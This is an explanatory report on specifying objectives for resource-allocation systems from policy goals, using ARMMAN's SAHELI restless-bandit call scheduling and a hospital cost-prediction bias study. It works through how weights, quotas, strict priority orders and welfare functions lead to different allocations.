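# Specifying Objectives for Resource-Allocation Systems from Natural-Language Policy Goals

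## How an allocation system uses its objective

A resource-allocation system is software that selects who receives something scarce, such as a donated kidney, a subsidised flat, a new clinic or a phone call from a health worker. The people in charge usually state their priorities as policy goals, which are sentences such as "prioritise low-income mothers". The software uses an objective, which consists of a mathematical function to maximise and limits such as a budget. Someone has to translate the policy goal into a function, and a function that seems faithful to the goal can still send the resource to the wrong people when a computer maximises it.

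Much of the research on that step has been tested on mMitra, a service that the Indian non-profit ARMMAN started in 2013. It sends free recorded messages on preventive care to women's phones through pregnancy and their child's infancy, in a language and time slot that each woman picks (ARMMAN, *mMITRA*). *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. So health workers also call some of the women to encourage them, answer questions and fix practical problems such as a badly chosen time slot.

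There are far too few health workers to phone every mother. They can make 1,000 live calls a week, while the program gets some 20,000 new enrolments a month (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*). At any one time 200,000 mothers are enrolled (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*), so about one in 200 can get a call in a given week. From April 2022 a system called SAHELI drew up the weekly list and sent it to an app on the health workers' phones. The project ran until the summer of 2025, and the deployed system served more than 350,000 mothers.

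### The restless bandit

SAHELI treats the weekly choice as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler faces many machines and can play only some of them. In the older version of the problem, a machine stays the same when nobody plays it. In the restless version, which Peter Whittle introduced in the late 1980s, every machine can change whether or not anyone plays it (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). This suits a phone programme because a woman may stop listening, or start again, without a call.

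In ARMMAN's version, each mother corresponds to a machine and each live call to a play. A mother is engaged (state 1) in a given week if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged (state 0) otherwise. The average message lasts a minute. Her chance of being engaged the next week depends on her current state and whether she receives a live call, which gives four probabilities for each mother.

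A new mother has no listening history, so the system estimates her four probabilities from her registration details, including age, education, income and who in the family owns the phone. For the first field study, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called. They pooled the data within each cluster, then trained a model to assign a newcomer to a cluster from her registration details alone. Later work at ARMMAN trained the predictor to maximize the listening that the resulting calls would produce, rather than the accuracy of the probabilities. Both versions already use income and age, but only to predict how a woman will respond to a call.

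The model uses the simplifying assumption that next week's state depends only on this week's state and the call. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, a 2024 paper on ARMMAN's larger programme, lists this assumption among SAHELI's limitations because people may not behave that way in many applications.

The bandit also has a budget, a reward function, and an allocation rule. The budget K is the maximum number of calls per week. The reward function assigns a number to each person's state each week, and the system adds these numbers up over people and weeks, usually giving later weeks slightly less weight. SAHELI's reward function is R(s) = s, so the reward is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 for one who isn't engaged. This is the default reward, used until someone asks for a new priority. The allocation rule takes everyone's current state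 and returns the list of people to call.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies such problems, an allocation rule is called a "policy". The same word often appears in this literature with an unrelated meaning, what an organisation wants. To avoid confusion, this report always uses "policy goal" for the priority expressed in words and "allocation rule" for what the software follows.

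### Ranking people by what a call is worth

Finding the best allocation rule requires considering every combination of states at once. If each mother can be in one of two states, 20 mothers have over a million combinations. For the 7,668 mothers in the group that SAHELI's forerunner managed in the first field study, the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits. Niño-Mora cites a proof that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists regard as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

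Whittle avoided this problem by scoring each person separately. Suppose the planner receives a bonus, in the same points as the reward, for every week in which it doesn't call a given mother. With no bonus, any call that does some good is worth making. As the bonus rises, it reaches a level at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. That level is her Whittle index. Xiong and colleagues write the index as the value of calling her now, including all later effects, minus the value of not calling. Each week the system looks up everyone's index and calls the K people with the highest indices.

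An example with invented figures shows what goes into the number. Neither mother A nor mother B is currently engaged. Suppose a call has no effect on a woman who is already engaged, and each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging next week without a call | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of engaging next week with a call | 0.40 | 0.90 |
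| Chance of staying engaged once engaged | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Value of being engaged rather than not | 3.57 | 1.10 |
| Whittle index | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The fourth row totals the points gained, over this and later weeks, from a mother being engaged this week rather than not. She earns one point this week and is more likely to be engaged next week. For A, the probability of being engaged next week is 0.90 if she is engaged now and 0.10 if she isn't, a difference of 0.80. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, each week's gain is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 times the previous week's, so the total is 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57 points. A call raises her chance of being engaged the following week by 0.30, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.30 × 3.57 = 0.96 points.

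B responds better to a call, with a rise of 0.40. But she stops and resumes engaging on her own, and hardly any of her head start lasts, so the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.40 × 1.10 = 0.40. The call therefore goes to A. A rule that maximised only next week's engagement would have picked B. Mate and colleagues found in simulation that such a rule did worse than choosing at random in a population mixing women who return unaided with women who may leave for good.

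The ranking is still an approximation. Whittle conjectured that it is close to optimal when the population and the budget are both large, and later work proved this under certain conditions. It can perform badly when each person can receive only one intervention. Xiong and colleagues point out that at ARMMAN's scale a mother got at most one live call, whereas the index is calculated as if the planner could call her again. In their simulation of patients using a breathing device for sleep apnoea, with one intervention allowed per patient, the Whittle ranking achieved 46% of the optimal rule's reward. A poor allocation can therefore result from the ranking method even when the reward function is correct.

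The first week of Mate and colleagues' field study shows how the default reward works in practice. Every call went to a mother who was not engaged, and the women called came from four clusters, mostly ones where a call had a high chance of working. Staff called a comparison group in order of enrolment, and the women they called came from twenty clusters. The default reward of one point for each engaged mother counts everyone's engagement equally, but it directed calls to where they would produce the most engagement, which may not be where the need is greatest.

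### Where a policy goal enters

Now suppose that ARMMAN wants to prioritise low-income mothers, and that B has a low income while A does not. The usual approach is to change the reward function so that an engaged low-income mother earns more than one point. If B's engagement earns w points, every term in her sum is multiplied by w, so her index becomes w × 0.40.

B's index is 0.79 when w = 2, so A still gets the call, and 1.19 when w = 3, so B gets it instead. The order flips at about w = 2.4. That threshold depends entirely on how these two women respond to calls, and nobody could work it out from the sentence "prioritise low-income mothers". Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) use a similar case in *Balancing Act*, in which one person's good state earns two points and another's earns one, and say that the first person is then more likely to receive the resource. "More likely" is correct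 because a weight only shifts the ranking, and whether the shift changes who gets a call depends on the gaps that were already there.

Some weights are much heavier. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a reward function for a request to favour older mothers. It gives 0.1 points for any engaged mother and 2 more if she is in the oldest age group, so an engaged mother in that group earns 21 times as much as any other. A younger mother would outrank one in the oldest group only if the younger mother's index under the default reward were more than 21 times as high.

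If a woman is as likely to engage without a call as with one, her index is zero, and no weight can raise it. An organisation that means "make sure these women hear from us" can't express that goal through a reward for engagement. It would have to put the goal into the limits instead, for instance by reserving some of the calls.

### The formal problem

Behari and colleagues state the task as a search with one maximisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

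- Inner problem: for a given reward function R, let π(R) be the allocation rule that earns the highest expected total of R over all people and weeks, within the budget.
- Outer problem: choose R so that F(π(R)) is as high as possible.

R can depend on each person's state and on features such as age or income. F, the true goal, measures how well an allocation rule achieves what the people responsible meant by their sentence.

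R and F can have different forms. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, so many different functions R do equally well on F. R assigns points to each person separately and the system adds them up, but F scores the rule as a whole, so it may depend on properties that no sum over individuals captures, such as how evenly the benefit is split between two groups. In that case, even the best available R may only come close to the best possible score on F.

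The structure predates its use in allocation. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who gives a machine a proxy reward, chosen so that the machine's behaviour scores well on the true reward. It credits this definition to earlier work by Singh and colleagues. Work on robots has kept the definition but lets the designer query F. In *STRIDE* (2025), which covers the movement of humanoid robots, F is a fitness function, and the designer gets a score by training the robot on a candidate reward and running it. In allocation, F is unwritten. If it exists at all, it is a shared understanding among a programme's staff, which no computer can query.

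Researchers therefore write their own F when they want to measure performance. Behari and colleagues, whose method has a language model propose R, wrote a reference reward for each of 16 requests and used it only to score the results. On their scale, 0 is the performance of random calling and 1 is that of a rule trained directly on the reference reward. The default reward averaged 0.57 in simulation. This shortfall is real, but it is measured against the researchers' reading of each request, which may differ from ARMMAN's.

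*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) describes listening to the automated calls as the observable objective that SAHELI optimises. ARMMAN runs the programme to improve the health of mothers and children, so the default reward was already a proxy for health before anyone asked for a priority. A reward weighted towards low-income mothers gives more points when they listen, rather than when their health improves.

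### Other ways to allocate

Restless bandits suit weekly choices among people whose condition keeps changing. Many allocation systems are simpler. A points list gives each applicant points for factors such as need and waiting time, then serves those with the highest totals first, as some housing and organ waiting lists do. An integer program chooses yes or no for each possible match or site to get the highest total value within the limits. A greedy coverage method adds sites one at a time, always choosing the one that reaches the most people not yet covered.

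Whoever sets up any of these systems must translate the policy goal into numbers and rules. On a points list, "prioritise families in unsafe housing" becomes a number of points, which determines how many years of waiting unsafe housing outweighs. In an integer program, it becomes a value in the objective or a constraint on the solution. For a coverage objective, someone must decide who counts as covered and whether everyone counts equally. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi (2026) worked with the country's health ministry and public health institute on which rural health posts to upgrade. A greedy method could maximise the number of people covered, with a proven guarantee on the result, but the coverage count left out preferences about the sites that the experts had expressed in words.

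## Reading a policy goal for who, what and how much

A health worker with a list of names could probably follow the goal "Prioritise older, low-income mothers", but it leaves open at least six questions that a programmer would have to answer to turn it into a reward function.

| Question | Some answers that the sentence allows |
|---|---|
| Who is in the favoured group? | Women over 35, or over 40; the lowest income bracket, or the lowest three; women who are both older and poor, or either |
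| What benefit counts? | Getting a call, listening to messages, being healthier |
| How much favour? | Enough to settle a tie, or enough to outrank almost anybody |
| Compared with what? | What the group gets now, what it would get from random calling, or its share of the population |
| What must not get worse? | Total listening, the engagement of some other group, or nothing in particular |
| Over what period? | Next week, the next three months, or the whole pregnancy |

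Every reward function contains an answer to all six, whether or not anybody chose it. If the programme's staff don't decide, the programmer does.

### Who is in the group

ARMMAN's records sort women into bands by age and income, so someone has to decide which bands a request refers to. Behari and colleagues did this for their 16 test requests, and their choices show how much the wording leaves open when it is turned into code. For "the oldest" they chose women aged 51 to 60. Hardly anyone is pregnant at that age, so a health worker who asks for "older" mothers probably means a different band. For the "bottom 12.5%" of incomes they chose the bracket from 0 to 5,000 and left out women with no income, who have their own bracket. For "the absolute lowest earners" they chose three brackets, from no income up to 10,000, which is a wider group even though the phrase sounds narrower. For "impoverished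 younger mothers" they used illiteracy as the sign of poverty. A request about women with "technical challenges" named no group.

In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues scored their results by assuming that "low" and "high" mean the single most extreme value of a characteristic. They repeated the scoring with the two or three most extreme values and saw very similar trends, which suggests that the choice of definition has little effect on comparisons between methods. The choice matters more to a woman in the second-lowest bracket, who belongs to the favoured group only if "low" covers more than the lowest value.

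The reader must also decide how the two characteristics combine. Suppose that, of 1,000 mothers, 200 are older, 400 have low incomes and 80 are both. If a mother must be both older and poor, the group has 80 members. If either is enough, it has 520. The original wording, "older, low-income mothers", suggests the first reading, and "older mothers and low-income mothers" suggests the second, but many sentences could be read either way. Behari and colleagues code a request for "both the youngest and oldest" as "or", because nobody is both, and an example about people who are "both older and rich" as "and".

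Verma and colleagues give two possible reward functions for a request to prioritise two groups, one that multiplies the two conditions and one that adds them. With the 1,000 mothers above, multiplying gives one point for each engaged mother among the 80 who meet both conditions, and nothing for the others. Adding gives two points for each engaged mother among those 80, one point for each among the 440 who meet a single condition, and nothing for the remaining 480. Either way, the system gets no points for some women's engagement, including that of women it used to call, even though the request was only to prioritise the two groups. Behari and colleagues avoid this by keeping 0.1 points for every engaged mother.

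### How much, compared with what, and for how long

Behari and colleagues gave the oldest mothers a 21-to-1 weighting, and they used the same numbers for all 16 requests. But every request asks for only a slight preference, "while still prioritizing all", which few people would take to mean a factor of 21.

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) also handled requests to "slightly prefer" certain mothers, but expressed the preference as a share of the calls. The instructions to the language model included the group's current share as a baseline and a target of 50%. The simulation had 800 mothers, half of them with low incomes, and up to 400 calls a round. Low-income mothers got 22% of the calls under the original reward and 75% with the added preference, while total engagement fell somewhat. The system overshot its target, which nobody could have determined from the word "slightly" alone.

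The choice of baseline can make a failure look like a success. A new reward function that scored 0.3 on Behari and colleagues' scale would beat random calling but still meet the request less well than the default reward, which averaged 0.57. Verma and colleagues compare each group's engagement with its engagement under the default reward, which seems closer to what a manager wants to know before approving a change.

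Users can also specify what must stay the same. A request can include a clause against shifting engagement between education levels, for example, or one asking for the highest total engagement. Without such a clause, nothing directs the system to protect groups that the request doesn't mention.

The period matters because the best person to call can change once later weeks count, as with mothers A and B. Verma and colleagues simulated 12 weeks, and Behari and colleagues tested over 10 steps. ARMMAN's messages continue through pregnancy and infancy, so a programme whose goal covers that whole time would have to check that a reward function still works as intended after the first three months.

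### Three meanings of "prioritise"

Even with all of that settled, the verb has at least three meanings in published systems.

- **More people served.** Xiong and Tambe count how many of the people who receive a call belong to the group, and divide by everyone who receives one.
- **More good outcomes.** Verma and colleagues add up the weeks in which members of the group are engaged, and compare the total with the total under the default reward.
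- **A larger share of all good outcomes.** Behari and colleagues take all the engaged weeks in a simulation and work out what percentage came from each group. Their language model sees these percentages when it chooses between candidate reward functions.

The first two can lead to different allocations when calls don't work equally well on everyone. A system can give low-income mothers more calls without getting any more of them to listen, if it calls women who would have listened anyway. It can also raise their engagement with fewer calls by choosing the women who respond best. An organisation that believes it owes these women calls would prefer the first result, and one that wants health information to get through would prefer the second.

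Unlike the other two, a group's share of good outcomes can rise when the group gains nothing and fall when it gains. Suppose 60 women in group A are engaged and 40 in group B, so B's share is 40%. If the number in A falls to 30, B's share rises to 57% (40 out of 70), though nobody in B gained anything. If A instead rises to 90 and B to 50, B's share drops to 36%, though ten more women in B are engaged. A share of *calls* doesn't have this problem as long as the system uses its whole budget, because the total number of calls is then fixed, unlike the total number of engaged women, and a group's share can rise only if it gets more calls.

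In one example from Behari and colleagues, the oldest group had 28.17% of the engaged weeks under one candidate and 31.65% under another. The language model chose the second, which the researchers took as a sign that it was choosing sensibly. It may have been, but the percentages alone can't show whether more older women were listening or fewer younger ones. Printing the number of engaged weeks beside each percentage would show which. The final scores in the same study don't have this problem because the reference reward adds up points for engagement without dividing by the total.

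### Health costs and health needs

A wrong answer on what benefit counts is easy to miss because the measure may look like a technical detail. The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. Many of them run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

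The stated goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The developers instead trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. They left race out of the inputs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment. For patients above the 55th, the software prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

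Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

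Both results can hold because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that affect poorer patients more, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust of the health system and discrimination within it. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also had less spent on surgery and specialists, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. A more accurate prediction of costs would still have reflected these differences.

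To see how much the choice of cost mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | These patients' share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
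|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which to use. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last.

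The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This is a good measure of the size of the gap, but not a forecast of what a new label would achieve, because the swap relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have and never moved sicker White patients above the cut-off.

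The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training process but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from development and doesn't show how patients fared under a revised product.

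The hospitals wanted to help the patients who would *benefit* most, and assumed that these were the ones with the greatest needs. Even a perfect measure of need would leave that assumption in place, and a nurse's phone calls may not be able to help the sickest patient much. SAHELI avoids the assumption by ranking women by how much difference a call is likely to make. The people running the programme have to decide whether the sickest patient should still come first, because they can't work that out from cost or a count of illnesses.

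### Problem formulation and construct validity

The developers had defensible reasons for choosing cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of "problem formulation", which means turning a vague concept into a variable that exists in the data.

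Passi and Barocas studied that work in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data-science team. They found that the team's definition of its problem was negotiated and kept changing, and that people rarely discussed it in ethical terms. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on how the problem is defined as on the resulting model. In the hospital case, the definition mattered more than the model, because the model was accurate and only its target was wrong.

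*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses the social science term "constructs" for things like need, poverty and engagement, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from something they can. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it stands for. Researchers can check this by asking whether the measure covers all the important parts of the construct, comparing it with other accepted measures, or looking at what happens when people act on it. Health cost does fairly well on the comparison, because sicker patients generally do cost more. But it fails when researchers make the comparison separately for Black and White patients, which is an argument for always comparing separately for each group that a policy goal names.

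The same checks apply to ARMMAN's measure, a message played for more than 30 seconds. The phone sometimes belongs to the mother's husband or family, so a message can count as heard when she didn't hear it. If that happens more often in low-income households, a reward for low-income mothers' engagement would partly count other people's listening. Nothing in these studies shows that it does, but ARMMAN records who owns the phone, so its staff could start by comparing phone ownership across income groups.

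Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what before choosing a measure. For the hospitals, the diagram would have shown ethnicity affecting access to care, and access to care affecting health costs. Data alone usually can't show which diagram is right, so drawing it takes people who know the field as well as people who know the software.

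### What vagueness is good for

All of this assumes that precision is worth having, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives reasons to doubt in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and they can also agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about the cases it covers. Sunstein thinks this is often good because it lets people act together without anyone having to lose an argument about first principles.

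Managers may agree to "prioritise low-income mothers" for different reasons. One may think that low-income women gain most from the messages, another that they have a claim to help whether or not it works especially well, and a third may want to satisfy a funder. When a programmer asks how many points a low-income mother should get if a call makes little difference to her, the first two managers discover that they want different things. Settling this takes time and goodwill, and the agreement may not survive.

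Vague wording also leaves room for judgement, which is lost when the goal becomes a weight in a reward function. For example, a health worker can notice that a woman just above the income line is in serious trouble and call her first.

The hospital study is one test of how much such judgement helps. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments and a lot of information about each patient, but they only reviewed patients the algorithm had already selected. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers' test couldn't distinguish the two. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but on these numbers even that is uncertain.

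An organisation that uses an optimiser can't leave its goal vague, because the software needs a number. If the managers avoid the argument, someone with less authority will pick that number. The managers may still be able to disagree about reasons. Sunstein's point about particular cases suggests that the three of them could compare two lists of women to call and agree on which is better without agreeing on why.

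## Choosing between weights, limits and welfare functions

Managers who agree on whom to favour and what counts as a benefit still have to choose the form of the objective. "Prioritise low-income mothers" can become a weight, a limit, a strict order of priorities or a welfare function (a formula that combines the benefits of several groups into one number). These forms can produce opposite allocations from the same data.

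A hypothetical programme serves 200 low-income mothers and 200 other mothers, and can make 100 calls. A call raises a low-income mother's chance of being engaged next week by 0.10 and any other mother's by 0.25. Each mother can get at most one call, and later weeks don't count.

| Objective | A sentence it fits | Calls to low-income mothers | Extra low-income mothers engaged | Extra other mothers engaged |
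|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 | "A low-income mother counts double" | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Weight of 3 | "A low-income mother counts triple" | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Quota of half | "At least half the calls go to low-income mothers" | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Strict order | "Low-income mothers first, then everyone else" | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Product of the two gains | "Help both groups without losing sight of the total" | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
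| Smaller of the two gains | "Help whichever group is gaining less" | 71 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

### Weights

With a weight of w on low-income mothers, a call to one of them scores 0.10 × w points and a call to anyone else scores 0.25. At w = 2, a call to a low-income mother scores 0.20, so the software gives all 100 calls to the other group. At w = 3, it scores 0.30, so all 100 go to low-income mothers. The switch comes at w = 2.5, where every possible split scores 25 points and the objective doesn't determine which one the software chooses.

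A manager who sets the weight at 2 follows the goal as written, since each low-income mother counts double, but none of them gets a call. A weight sets how much of one outcome the programme will give up for another. It doesn't set any group's share of the calls, which also depends on how well calls work, as with mothers A and B. If the effect on low-income mothers were 0.13 instead of 0.10, they would get every call at the same weight of 2. So a weight suits an organisation that can say how much of one outcome it would trade for another, perhaps after its staff have compared some pairs of outcomes.

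Low-income mothers go from getting no calls to getting all of them because the mothers within each group are identical. Suppose the effect of a call instead falls steadily from 0.20 for the most responsive low-income mother to zero for the least responsive, and from 0.50 to zero in the other group. The group averages are still 0.10 and 0.25, but the allocation now changes gradually with the weight, which is easier to accept. Low-income mothers get no calls at a weight of 1, 33 at 2, 50 at 2.5 and 64 at 3.

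Weights are even harder to interpret when the two quantities have different units. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) discusses objectives that add total benefit to a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. It is hard to say how many engaged mothers a change of 0.1 in that coefficient should be worth.

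### Limits and quotas

An organisation that cares about the share itself can set it as a limit. The software still maximises total engagement, but only over allocations that give low-income mothers at least half the calls. They get exactly 50 calls, because exceeding the limit has no value in the objective and each further call moved to them lowers the total by 0.15.

The quota lowers total extra engagement from 25 to 17.5, which managers can see before approving it. They may overlook that low-income mothers get half the calls but only 5 of the 17.5. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse case, a diabetes programme that lends out a few blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, another improves more slowly, and a third improves with or without one. Maximising the total favours the quick responders.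 Equal shares would send monitors to the third group, which doesn't need them, leaving fewer for the other two.

The limit can instead apply to the outcome, for example "at least five more low-income mothers engaged". With the figures above, this also gives them 50 calls. If the effect of a call on low-income mothers fell to 0.08, a quota of half would still give them 50 calls, but only four more would engage. The outcome limit would raise their calls to 63. Below an effect of 0.05, even 100 calls couldn't engage five more mothers, and the software would report that no allocation meets the limit, so someone has to decide in advance what to do in that case.

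### A strict order of priorities

Under a strict order such as "low-income mothers first", the software finds the best result for low-income mothers and uses results for everyone else only to break ties. In this example, low-income mothers get all 100 calls, as they do with a weight of 3. With a weight, however, a large enough benefit to the other group could shift calls to that group, while a strict order would keep all 100 with low-income mothers even if each call raised their chance of engaging by only 0.001.

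Strict orders work better when satisfying the first priority takes few resources. If there were only 30 low-income mothers, they would get 30 calls and the other group would get 70, raising the total number engaged by 20.5.

In the reverse order, "maximise engagement, and favour low-income mothers where there's a choice", the second priority would usually have no effect, even though the rule sounds like a moderate version of the policy goal. It applies only to exact ties, which estimated probabilities almost never produce. Adding a tolerance helps: if managers accept a total up to 10% below the maximum, low-income mothers get 16 calls.

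Some systems combine a strict order with other aims. Chen and Hooker examine one that McElfresh and Dickerson proposed for kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors swap donors. It combines a preset ranking of the parties with total benefit. With three or more parties, a tiny gain for one can sharply lower the system's welfare score, which casts doubt on whether the score identifies the better match.

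### Welfare functions

A welfare function suits a request to help several groups without letting any of them fall too far behind. The most common family is the generalised p-mean. For N groups with positive benefits x₁ to x_N, it is

M_p = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_N^p) / N]^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more the function favours the group with the smallest benefit. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so maximising it maximises the total. This is the *utilitarian* case. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the N-th root of the product of the benefits, which economists call *Nash* welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining. As p goes to minus infinity, only the smallest benefit counts. This is the *egalitarian* case, often linked to the philosopher John Rawls. Values above 1 reward inequality. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes the limit as p goes to infinity, where only the best-off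 person counts, and describes it as largely a measure of unfairness.

If the benefits are the two groups' gains, low-income mothers get no calls at p = 1, 29 at p = 0.5, 50 at p = 0, 61 at p = −1 and 71 in the egalitarian case. A fixed weight couldn't produce these in-between answers, which arise because the weight changes with the gains. For a given p, one additional engaged mother in the group with the smaller gain is worth (larger gain ÷ smaller gain)^(1 − p) mothers in the other group. At p = 0 this weight is very high while low-income mothers have gained almost nothing, and it falls as they gain more. At 50 calls each, the gains are 12.5 and 5, so the weight is 2.5. At that weight, a call to either group is equally valuable, so moving another call either way reduces welfare.

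The way benefit is measured limits which values of p planners can use. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates older results on which functions satisfy a standard set of conditions, depending on how far people's benefits are comparable. If planners can tell only who is worse off, they can use only the smallest benefit or the largest, and if they can compare only the sizes of gains, they can use only the sum. The rest of the family requires a common scale with a true zero, so that it is meaningful to say one person benefits twice as much as another. A count of engaged mothers meets this requirement, but a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 may not.

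The formula also doesn't depend on which group is which. Low-income mothers do well in the egalitarian case only because calls are less effective for them. If the two effects were swapped, the same function would give them 29 calls. A p-mean of gains is therefore a poor translation of "prioritise low-income mothers", though a good one of "be fair to both groups".

Some researchers count this blindness as an advantage, because nobody has to decide which groups deserve protection. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) tests the idea on loans, using a German dataset of 1,000 people. A model trained on 800 of them predicted repayment for the other 200, who served as applicants to a bank with limited funds. When the bank maximised total benefit, older applicants received a larger share of what they had requested than younger ones, because the model rated them as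 safer. Maximising Nash welfare narrowed this gap, but the bank approved a smaller share of the requested money overall.

### Gains, levels and group sizes

So far, the welfare functions have been applied only to gains from the calls. Suppose instead that the programme applies them to everyone who is engaged, and that 60 low-income mothers and 100 of the others would be engaged without any calls. The egalitarian function now gives all 100 calls to low-income mothers, because fewer of them are engaged however the calls are split. Nash welfare gives them none, 50 fewer than when it counted only gains. The product it maximises is 60 × 125 = 7,500 if the other group gets every call, 65 × 112.5 = 7,312.5 with an even split, and 70 × 100 = 7,000 if low-income mothers get every call. Chen and Hooker make a related point about Nash's bargaining argument, which measures gains from what each side would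 have without a deal. If that starting point is unfair, the result can be too.

The egalitarian function can also greatly reduce the total benefit. If a call raised a low-income mother's chance by only 0.01, the function would give that group 96 calls, and each group would gain about one engaged mother. Chen and Hooker give the example of a patient with an incurable disease, who receives nearly all the resources while everyone else falls to the same low level. Capping what that patient can receive doesn't solve the problem, because distributing the remaining resources would not increase the function's value.

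Killian and colleagues built both functions into restless bandits. In the egalitarian version, the software hands out the budget one unit at a time, always to the group with the lowest average result so far. In the Nash version, each unit goes to the group whose result would rise by the largest proportion. This favours small groups, because one more engaged person is a bigger proportional rise for a group of five than for a group of 25. To correct for this, the researchers ran the calculation as if all groups were the same size, then scaled the budgets back to the groups' actual sizes.

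They tested the methods in simulations in which the planner knew how everyone would respond. One simulation had 100 people in five groups, two of which barely responded to help. When the budget was large, the egalitarian version directed much of it to those two groups with little result, while the corrected Nash version concentrated on the three that responded. In a simulated maternal phone programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls a week, the fairer methods made outcomes two to four times more equal across groups, measured by the Gini coefficient, and total engagement fell by at most 15%. That loss is much smaller than in the 100-call example, where equalising gains reduced the total by over 40%. The size of the loss depends mainly on how differently the groups respond.

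Hooker and Williams proposed a compromise with a threshold that managers may find easier to interpret than p, because it has the same units as the benefit. Groups within the threshold of the worst-off group get special priority, and the function goes back to maximising the total when fairness would reduce it too much. A small change in the threshold can still change the allocation sharply. In the 100-call example, low-income mothers get no calls with a threshold of 10 engaged mothers and 71 calls with a threshold of 11. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a further problem with three or more groups. When every group is within the threshold, the score depends only on the worst-off one, so the software may treat very different results for the remaining groups as equally good.

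### When a weighted sum can reach every good option

An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. In the 100-call example, every split that uses all the calls is Pareto-optimal, because helping one group more always means helping the other less. Most people would want to choose a Pareto-optimal option, so it matters whether maximizing a weighted sum can select every such option.

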